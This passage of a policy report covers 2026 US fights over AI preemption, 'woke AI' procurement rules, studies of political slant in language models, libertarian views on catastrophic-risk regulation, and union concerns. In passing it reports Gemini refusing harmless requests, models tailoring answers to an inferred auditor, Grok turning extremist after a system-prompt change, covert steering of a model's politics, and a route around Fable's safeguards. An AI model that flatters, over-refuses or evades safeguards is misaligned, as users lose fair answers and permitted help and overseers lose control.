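| March 20 | White House framework | A "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 4 | Draft bill by Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | A three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, with twice-yearly federal audits of the largest developers |
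| July 1 | Federal Trade Commission's draft policy statement | Laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation |
| By November | FRONTIER Act, by the same two representatives | No new state duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting; rules protecting minors stay |
| November 19 | Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | State laws stay if they protect people more than the federal law does |

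None of the bills is law. They have restricted the states less since the ten-year moratorium, but populist Republicans deserve only part of the credit. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats attacked the June draft, some within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. The November revision came after Democrats had won the House.

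The populist right has shown that it can help block a bill when Republicans need nearly every vote. Passing a bill is harder because it takes more than a handful of senators.

### Humans First

In May 2026, some of these conservatives asked for policies much closer to the AI safety movement's program. More than 60 Trump allies signed a letter to the president calling for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of dangerous frontier models before release. This went further than Biden's executive order, which had only required reports. The signers compared AI to aviation and nuclear systems, and warned that models could help people design biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*.

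Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was a leader of the Tea Party, the anti-government movement of the early Obama years, and helped organize the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Bannon and Steinhauser also signed. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported that about three dozen of the signers were church leaders, so more than half of the people its headline calls Trump allies were clergy rather than political figures.

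Trump's June 2 order left testing voluntary, so it did not meet the letter's main demand. Kremer still claimed it as a win, and it was better for her side than no order.

The group began as a coalition of left and right. According to Raw Story, it later split into separate wings because the organizers decided that the two sides spoke different political languages and needed different strategies. The wings still had people in common. *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* (Schmad, 2026), published by Fox News in July, reported that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests against data centers.

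Some of the organizing on the right comes from the AI safety movement. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute signed the May letter, as The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* noted. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Public First Action, which Anthropic helps to fund, announced the project in July to win conservatives over to AI safeguards. Money like this can make a movement look bigger than it is, but it does not explain why 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium a year earlier, or why Hawley was among the first to attack it.

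On September 15, 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke back to back at the Future of Life Institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. Bannon said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". They disagreed sharply about China (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to domestic rules. It is hard to see how one bill could do both, since a treaty needs Beijing's cooperation, which a technology blockade would make less likely.

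A month later, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Most progressives would find the visa restrictions especially hard to accept.

### What Trump voters think

The most detailed polling of Trump voters on these questions comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which also campaigns on the issue. It had warned against preemption several times before running the survey, and Toscano, one of the survey's two authors, later signed the Humans First letter.

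For the January 2026 report, Toscano and Lyman Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, combining a national sample with larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Nationally, 71% of voters saw AI as "concerning" or "a big threat". About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI at home and in business. An earlier institute poll, from September 2025, also found strong support for penalizing companies. According to the report, majorities of both Trump and Harris supporters favored regulation, which fits the Annenberg center's results for Republicans. Annenberg has no campaign to promote, so the agreement makes the institute's result more believable.

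The researchers also tested five statements with the speakers' names removed.

| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
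| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Comparing Hawley with Sacks is more useful than comparing the statement on moral discernment with Andreessen's, because Hawley and Sacks each take a side that a reasonable person could reject. The other comparison is not quite fair, since hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, while Andreessen's statement also calls AI perhaps the best thing civilization has ever created.

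In one experiment, researchers described an imaginary candidate for Congress to each person, randomly choosing the candidate's party and one of three positions: liability for harm to children, limits on state AI laws (preemption), or faster permits for data-center power. People then said whether the description made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump supporters in the 17 states where he did best in 2024 said they were less likely to vote for Republicans who backed preemption, while those in the states where he did worst said they were more likely to. Across the country, his supporters were roughly neutral.

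One possible explanation is that conservatives in Tennessee trust their state legislature more than the federal government, while conservatives in California would welcome the federal government overruling their state. But the results are fragile because respondents are split among two parties, three positions, three groups of states and two kinds of voter. That makes 36 combinations, with about 170 people in each on average and probably fewer in Democratic states. Toscano and Stone advise readers to take what people say about switching their vote "with a grain of salt". They also conclude that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" are winners for politicians, which does not fit their finding about Republicans in Democratic states.

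### The tech right's reply

Sacks dismissed Humans First as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". When Cruz withdrew his compromise with Blackburn, he blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that wanted blue states to "mandate woke AI". Newser pointed out that Cruz did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed him.

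The tech right also responds to the complaints directly. Trump's team says AI will create "a lot" of new jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Andreessen calls developing AI an obligation to "our children" because he expects it to cure diseases and make them richer. Neither answer will satisfy someone like Hawley, who wants to know what happens to the people whose jobs disappear first, or a parent whose child is talking to a chatbot.

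The industry's best argument is that companies would face different rules in each state. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian ally on this question, defended the Blackburn compromise as an answer to a "patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws". But Reason, which also supports light regulation, counted nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 more that were only proposals. Still, 50 different sets of rules would burden a start-up more than Google. And because companies prefer to sell one product nationwide, a strict California law could decide what a chatbot may tell a family in Tennessee, which Blackburn's voters would strongly oppose. The moratorium would have prevented that, but it would also have blocked Texas from enforcing Paxton's law to protect children.

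## Is making AI models safe a form of political censorship?

Some of what developers have called safety work has been political. Most of the models that researchers tested in 2025 leaned left by default, and Google once tuned an image generator so strongly to show diverse people that it drew popes and Vikings of the wrong race or sex. But "political censorship" poorly describes a rule that stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen. The government's remedy for political bias could also become a way to police opinions.

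### The argument

Conservatives who object to "woke AI" usually point out that developers train models to refuse some requests and to phrase other answers in approved ways. They add that the people who write the rules mostly lean left, and conclude that "safety" spreads those people's politics to millions of users, most of whom never see the rules.

The starting point is true, and developers acknowledge it. The claim about the rule-writers is plausible, because many of the AI safety movement's funders and AI companies' employees give to Democrats. But people can write fair rules about subjects they have opinions on, as judges are supposed to. So the conclusion needs evidence about what the models tell users.

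### How slant could get in

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. If that text contains more newspaper articles and academic papers than talk radio transcripts, the model may pick up more of their assumptions before anyone at the company has made a political decision.

The developer then trains the model to give better answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model to score well with the second. This can turn a small lean among the raters into a large one in the model. Suppose two answers about the death penalty start out equally likely, and 60 of 100 raters prefer the one that favors abolition, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The developer chooses how hard to push the model toward high-scoring answers, and a strong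 push can raise those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model would then favor abolition about 98 times in 100.

Developers also write rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and use them in training. Finally, whoever runs a chatbot can add filters and a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A single sentence in the system prompt can change the tone of every answer.

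### From Gemini to the 2025 order

In February 2024, people asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of Vikings, popes and America's founders, and got figures of the wrong race or sex. Some asked for German soldiers from 1943 and got Black and Asian people in uniform. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on February 22. The company explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where that made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

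Google tuned Gemini's image generator to fix a real fault, because earlier generators tended to draw a white man when asked for a doctor. The tuning is still the best single piece of evidence for the conservative charge of political censorship, since Google itself described it. But it is weak evidence of how Gemini would answer a question on taxes or abortion.

Republican officials began to investigate AI companies. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies to ask whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech through AI. That July Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Jordan's question about government pressure was reasonable, but Bailey was himself applying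 government pressure by threatening companies over an opinion he disliked.

Later in July, Trump signed the order on "woke AI". He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published as Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), retells the Gemini episode without naming Google. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

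- **Truth-seeking:** models must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and admit uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers to suit an ideology.

The neutrality principle has a large exception. Developers may build in a political judgment if the user asks for it or can easily find out about it, and a vendor can comply by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents. In that respect the order resembles a labeling rule. The order covers only models the government buys, and it advises officials to be "hesitant to regulate" models sold to everyone else.

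### How agencies applied it

The White House budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their buying rules. Agencies must at least ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad answers. They can ask for more, including system prompts, details of filters and the results of bias tests. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office renews it.

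Agencies turned the order into quite different contract terms. The Department of Energy's terms, set out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), are stricter than the order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, loosened its terms instead. Its March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of dogma, and its June draft dropped the example, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that the final version mostly abandoned the language of "unbiased AI principles".

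| Document | What it requires | If the vendor fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | No deliberate partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them | Contract ends after a chance to fix the problem; vendor pays the cost of removing the model |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No systematic favor or disfavor toward any "political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default | Withheld payment, suspended functions, a bad mark on the vendor's record, termination |
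| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity | Government may suspend use at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

The Energy Department's wording is very hard to satisfy because it requires models to answer factually without disfavoring a viewpoint, and a model that tells a user vaccines do not cause autism disfavors one. Many contractors also resell models they did not build. A trade group quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) told the GSA that such companies generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

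The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the template language to the risk of each purchase.

### Do models lean left?

Ordinary users, including many Democrats, think AI models lean left. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. One answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness". It did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

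This method has the advantage of using the kind of written answers people actually read. But it measures perceptions, and a true statement can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three standard political questionnaires, and all six leaned left on all three. On the 500 most partisan questions from Pew surveys, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time.

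When the researchers then added one sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. It rose to between 85% and 93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The models' answers partly reflected what the person seemed to want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy.

When nobody gave an identity, the models mostly inferred that a researcher, pollster or academic was asking, often because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer that person wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Telling the models that an academic was asking barely changed their answers, which is consistent with their having already inferred it. Törnberg and Schimmel do not conclude that the lean is an illusion. A conservative who doesn't mention his politics may well get left-leaning answers,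 though a questionnaire is a poor guide to how far the models will lean in an ordinary conversation.

Forced choices also mislead by making a model pick a side when it would normally lay out both, as in the death penalty debate. The pick may change with the wording of the question, and few users would ever see it, but it goes on record as the model's "view".

Anthropic tried to avoid this in a test that it published in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an argument in favor of the Democratic approach to health care and one for the Republican approach, and checked whether a model helped both sides equally well. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of pairs, and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic was testing its own product with its own model as the grader, so outsiders should repeat the exercise. (OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show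 political bias is less useful still, because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.)

The three approaches rank companies differently. The Political Compass, one of Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires, is scored here from -2 (left) to +2 (right).

| Developer | Political Compass | Slant that users saw | Even-handed pairs in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | -1.23 | No clear slant | 97% |
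| DeepSeek | -1.23 | No clear slant | Not tested |
| OpenAI | About -1.1 to -1.2 | The most left-leaning | 89% |
| xAI | Not tested | Second most left-leaning | 96% |

Google's and DeepSeek's models had the most left-wing questionnaire scores, but people who read their answers perceived them as closest to neutral. The studies used different versions of the models, which may explain some of the discrepancy. But an official who wanted to disqualify a particular company could probably find a test that its models fail.

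*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models were more progressive on cultural questions than models whose weights anyone can download. But the models it tested often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning, which would be surprising if they treated the left as the center.

Since companies have replaced nearly all of these models, the results may not describe what people use in December 2026.

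### Can a neutrality rule be censorship?

A week after Trump signed the order, the Brennan Center (2025), a liberal legal institute, argued that the order would promote censorship. The text gives that fear some support. Its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", so the government is labeling certain ideas about race as ideology while telling developers to be neutral. The GSA's final clause no longer lists any ideas, but it lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". Vendors cannot know those factors in advance, and a Democratic president could use the same words against conservative content.

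The order's defenders can fairly reply that every buyer decides what to buy, and a civil servant should not have to use a chatbot that lectures. A company could also give the government a separate version with its own system prompt. The danger of censorship is greater if companies find it easier to change the model for everyone. Hall, whose research found a left-leaning slant, points out in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not explained how to measure bias or how to avoid sliding into censorship.

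### Grok

Elon Musk promoted his company xAI's chatbot, Grok, as an alternative to woke AI, yet users in the 2025 study rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning. That is some evidence against the theory that a model's slant comes from the politics of the people in charge. The training text, or habits that many developers share, may matter more.

But owners can deliberately change a model's politics. In July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line and apologized. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) shows that developers could make such changes more precisely. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam found a pattern of activity inside one model that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening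 or removing the pattern shifted what the model wrote. A company could use this method to shift a model toward either party, and users would have no easy way to notice.

In August 2025, more than 30 consumer and advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of government, arguing that it violated Trump's neutrality order, Axios (2025) reported. Most of the groups opposed much of Trump's agenda and were using his rule against his ally. The government still agreed to let agencies buy Grok through March 2027, according to a Public Citizen press release carried by Common Dreams. Officials may have had other reasons, such as price, but the decision makes it harder to believe that they apply the rule equally to left and right.

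### Which safety rules are political?

Keeping a model from helping people do dangerous things is a different goal from setting its political tone. Conservatives and progressives both have reason to want a model that won't lie to the people supervising it or explain how to spread a disease. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also about what the military could do with a model, not about the model's opinions.

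Developers can also reduce political slant separately from safety measures. When Westwood and his colleagues told models to take a neutral stance, people saw less slant and rated the answers as better, and the researchers did not have to remove any safeguards against weapons.

One way to distinguish safety rules from political censorship is to swap the politics of a request and see whether the model's answer changes. A refusal to design a pathogen stays the same whoever asks. A model that will write a rude poem about Trump but not about Biden fails this test, even if the refusal is labeled "safety."

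The swap is less useful for rules on hate speech, gender identity or election misinformation, because the two sides disagree about which statements do harm. The conservative charge of censorship is strong here, since a developer that labels its answer "safety" is presenting a contested judgment as a technical one. The developer could instead publish the rule and defend it as a judgment, which Trump's order would permit.

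## What do libertarians say about regulating catastrophic AI risk?

Most libertarians don't want the government to approve AI models before release or tell developers in advance how to make them safe. They would rather let victims sue and have the state punish harm afterwards. Catastrophic AI risk is the hardest case for that approach, because a company may be unable to pay for a disaster, and the lessons of an irreversible disaster come too late. By 2026 some libertarians had accepted a limited role for the state, partly because of these problems and partly because they feared a worse outcome.

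### What regulators cannot know

Libertarians say officials can't collect the knowledge they would need to foresee what AI will do. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument in 1945, when he wrote that no planner can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, writes in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (2026) that claiming to know where AI is headed is like "presuming to know everywhere the internet was headed in 1996".

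In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute favors "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop new tools without asking first, because people learn by trial and error. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which developers must wait for a regulator's approval.

Trial and error works only if people can recover from the error. Thierer quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that the approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Thierer partly agrees, and accepts that autonomous weapons may need some precautionary regulation because the danger is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. But he thinks a global ban on advanced AI would fail, since countries would not comply and code is hard to control. He also points out that people can do AI research at home on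 ordinary computers, though this argument is weaker for frontier models, which few companies can afford to train.

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends partly on how a company releases its model. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down Fable, a commercial version of its hacking-capable model Mythos, within days of releasing it. Nobody can shut down a model whose weights are public, because, as Just Security points out, it then exists permanently. Even when a model can be shut down, doing so would not get rid of a pathogen someone had already made with its help.

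The knowledge argument is also stronger against rules that dictate how to build a safe model than against rules that require a test. Officials can require a test without already knowing how to build a safe model, because the test is a way of finding out.

### Who benefits from the rules

Public choice economists assume that people pursue their own interests in politics as they do in markets. A large AI company has a lot at stake in a licensing rule and can pay lobbyists to shape it. Its customers each lose a little and have no reason to fight it. Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $20 million safety review would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a start-up with $40 million.

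Daniel Lyons argued that compulsory vetting would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group. David Sacks made a more personal version of this argument when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

The argument helps predict who will gain from a rule, but a rule that benefits Anthropic could also prevent an attack. Legislators can protect start-ups by exempting them. The June 2026 draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, for example, would require safety reports only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But an exemption would not stop the largest companies from persuading their regulator to be lenient. Such leniency may be the worse problem for catastrophic risk, because the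 public would believe someone was checking the companies.

### Benefits nobody sees

Thierer writes of the hidden costs "of saying no". When a regulator approves a drug that kills people, their families know whom to blame, but hardly anyone finds out when it delays a drug that would have saved people. For AI, the hidden costs he lists include products that never appear, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs.

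Whether these losses outweigh a risk of catastrophe depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion, and that a testing rule would prevent half of such disasters. The rule would also delay the model, costing the public $50 billion or $250 billion in benefits, depending on how long the tests take. The expected damage avoided is the chance of disaster times $5 trillion.

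| Chance of disaster without the rule | Expected damage avoided | Net result if delay costs $50 billion | Net result if delay costs $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 billion | Loss of $45 billion | Loss of $245 billion |
| 1% | $50 billion | Breaks even | Loss of $200 billion |
| 5% | $250 billion | Gain of $200 billion | Breaks even |
| 10% | $500 billion | Gain of $450 billion | Gain of $250 billion |

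With the shorter delay, someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand should oppose the rule and someone who puts it at one in twenty should support it, even if they agree on the value of liberty and on how much harm the delay would do.

Delay can also be dangerous. Kristian Stout argues in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) that people will need widely available AI to defend themselves against AI attacks. If the rule slowed those defenses and raised the chance of another $10 trillion disaster by half a percentage point, it would add $50 billion in expected damage, canceling all the damage avoided in the 1% row.

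Winter and Bullock come close to the opposite view in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that if governments accept that transformative AI may arrive soon, "virtually anything" that even marginally improves the odds of a good outcome is worth its cost. The example would favor their view more if it included human extinction, which is hard to price. But a government still has to know that a rule improves the odds, and Stout argues that some rules might worsen them.

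### Powers that outlast the emergency

Libertarians also fear what a government would do with power over computing. In a post on *Articles by Adam Thierer*, Thierer warns against accepting the real danger of authoritarian control over computation and science to avoid a hypothetical danger from powerful AI. Such control may be hard to end. An essay in Lawfare argues that "laws, like zombies, are hard to kill" unless they include an expiry date. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, points to China, where a light registration rule for algorithms gradually turned into a licensing system that also checks models' ideology. China was already a one-party state, so its example doesn't show how likely this is in America.

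The Fable episode gave libertarians an American example. Anthropic released Fable, with safeguards against misuse, soon after Trump's June order left testing voluntary. When officials then heard of a way around some of the safeguards, they used export controls to bar all foreigners from Fable and Mythos, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The models came back weeks later, after private negotiations.

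Juan Londoño of Cato argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026) that the government's handling of Fable was licensing in disguise. He opposes licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses drugs, but the FDA at least has to follow a law, give reasons and allow appeals. In Fable's case, he writes, the government relied on verbal evidence and the public learned of its concerns from the press. The progressive Center for American Progress made a similar complaint about unchecked presidential power over frontier models, so this fear is no longer limited to libertarians.

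The episode supports libertarians' fear of the state but undermines one of their usual remedies, opposing licensing laws, because the government blocked the models even though Congress had passed no such law. The restrictions did not outlast the emergency, but officials can use export controls the same way again.

### Liability and insurance

Many people who dislike advance regulation prefer liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and officials don't have to predict them in advance.

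This reason weakens when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, gives an example in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Suppose an attacker uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion in damage, and the company is worth $800 billion. Its owners can lose at most $800 billion, so victims or taxpayers bear the other $4.2 trillion. Once the damage passes $800 billion, the company has no financial reason to limit it further.

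Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed ways to close this gap. His short summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two weaknesses in current law. Victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's loss. Weil would replace the negligence test with strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. He would also require insurance, in amounts that increase with a model's dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

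Weil would use punitive damages in smaller cases to deter disasters too large to insure. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes this as letting people sue over harm that is "nearly catastrophic". Suppose an AI agent disrupts several hospitals, and one in 100 such failures would instead cause Ball's $5 trillion disaster. Courts could make developers bear the missing $4.2 trillion by adding about $42 billion to the damages for each of the roughly 99 smaller accidents expected per disaster. Developers would then have a strong reason to prevent the failure before it caused a disaster.

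The scheme depends on developers expecting smaller accidents to come first. It also requires courts to estimate the odds of a disaster that has not happened, and Huddleston doubts that regulators have that kind of foresight. Ball objects to liability for a different reason. He says he despises the idea of judges and juries second-guessing how companies design algorithms. Weil acknowledges that liability has limits and considers what other policies might fill the gaps, but in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) he rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps left by regulators.

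Insurers could help by charging careless developers more. But Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that owes nothing for an accident has little to insure. Compulsory insurance is also a form of advance permission, because a developer that no insurer will cover could not proceed. A libertarian might still prefer it to a government license, since a developer refused by one insurer can try another.

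### Disclosure, private auditors and open competition

Disclosure rules require companies to publish how they test their models and handle dangers. These rules can make liability more effective, because a court can compare what a company promised with what it did. In June 2026 the Cato Institute praised the disclosure rules in the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which would make large developers "show their work" and leave a written record.

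Under the draft, government-licensed private auditors would check the companies twice a year. Ball favors putting such private bodies between the state and the developers. In *Leviathan Waking*, he credits the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who separates democratic questions from technical ones. Elected politicians would decide how much catastrophic risk to tolerate, and competing private regulators would work out how to keep companies within that limit.

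Stout doubts that such auditors would be independent, because the companies they judge would pay them. He compares them to credit-rating agencies, which had the same conflict of interest. Competition could make this worse if developers chose the most lenient auditor. The government would then have to withdraw licenses from bad auditors, so the system, as Stout says, would still depend on the state. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would also protect auditors from most lawsuits unless they committed willful misconduct, so a careless auditor would face little legal risk.

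Stout would prefer clear laws against particular misuses, and perhaps identity checks on customers who want the most dangerous capabilities. Otherwise he would let companies compete to spread defensive tools. The case for relying on defensive tools is more persuasive for hacking than for biology, because a defender can use AI to find and repair a software flaw quickly, while a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

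### Disagreements among libertarians

Ball calls himself a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy" and opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". He is skeptical that AI will wipe out humanity, but he wants the state to manage the risk of catastrophic misuse, because defense is a basic reason for having a state and markets give companies too little incentive to prevent such disasters. He also expects security agencies to try to control frontier AI once they understand it, and he wants to define their role before then. He supports transparency requirements and whistleblower protections because he thinks they would be useful in almost any future. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes applying frontier rules to large developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses.

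In 2026 Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to Biden, wrote a New York Times essay calling for "appropriate guardrails", according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*. Ball has denied being a "closet Democrat".

He says most libertarians who share his fear of the state deny that catastrophic risks exist. This is partly true. A Cato Institute (2024) briefing paper discussed fears of AI "doomsdays" under a heading about "moral panic". But Thierer had accepted some precaution about weapons a year earlier, and Stout says AI is of course risky.

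Libertarians generally accept that the state may stop people from harming others, so few would object to a law against using AI to attack a hospital. They disagree about whom to restrain and when. Stout would mainly target the misuse, Weil would make the developer pay for the harm, and Ball wants oversight of the developer before anyone is hurt.

Libertarians also disagree about overriding state AI laws. Thierer has supported a "learning period" moratorium, and he and Ball wrote together in 2025 that state rules threaten innovation and free speech. Senator Rand Paul took the other side on federalist grounds, arguing that a bad state law does less damage than a bad national one and that people can move away from it. Cato replies that large companies may adopt California's or New York's rules nationwide, so moving might not help. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group,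 fears in *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* that Washington would override the states and then regulate AI itself.

### The 2026 proposals and elections

In March, the Cato Institute called Senator Marsha Blackburn's 291-page draft bill a "kitchen sink" of internet and AI regulation.

Cato viewed the Obernolte-Trahan draft much more favorably in June, because a clear law would replace the White House's improvised control over releases. It still worried about capture in the licensing of auditors, and it disliked that most major provisions would expire after three years, leaving the system exposed to "volatile political winds". Libertarians usually propose expiry dates to keep laws from lasting indefinitely, but these dates also reduce the certainty that companies want.

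In August, Londoño said that Trump's voluntary testing framework would reassure no one while it stayed unpublished (*Cato's Londoño*, 2026). The libertarian magazine Reason focused on the left. Its editor, Katherine Mangu-Ward, subtitled her essay *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) "Certainly not Bernie Sanders on AI". Sanders and Representative Greg Casar later introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

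After Democrats won Congress in November, Hashim judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Londoño titled his post on the subject *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). In July he had asked Congress for a law covering only significant risks, with clear limits on regulators and room for industry-led development. If Congress and Trump can't agree on a law, the White House will keep the informal power over frontier models that Londoño considers worse than an FDA for AI.

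## How do unions, civil-rights groups and progressives describe the dangers of AI?

Unions, civil-rights groups and anti-monopoly writers worry more about what employers, landlords, police and technology companies will do with AI than about AI acting on its own. Their usual remedies are union contracts, discrimination law and antitrust enforcement, all of which predate AI. In 2023 some progressives dismissed talk of human extinction as a distraction. By December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the best-known progressive in the Senate, was warning that AI could wipe out humanity and blaming that danger on the power of the companies that build it.

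### Jobs and bargaining power

The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, has nearly 15 million members. According to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025), the federation published its first AI agenda in October 2025 and wants AI to benefit everyone, "not just tech billionaires and corporate shareholders".

The AFL-CIO is concerned about more than layoffs. The union website Union Label points out that employers already use AI to hire, monitor, evaluate and fire people, often without asking them first. A manager who can track every minute of a shift can set a faster pace, and workers who know software could replace them are less able to refuse it. The federation's remedies include stronger collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and copyright protection, according to The School Leader's *AFL-CIO Launches “Workers First Initiative on AI”*.

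Hollywood actors struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that requires studios to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and to pay the actor for it. Studios may still use AI-generated performers who don't resemble any real person, but they have to notify the union.

Teachers' unions have both fought the AI companies and worked with them. At a 2026 press conference with Sanders, Becky Pringle of the National Education Association said robots "cannot replace human teachers" (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, also spoke. The year before, her union had accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI.

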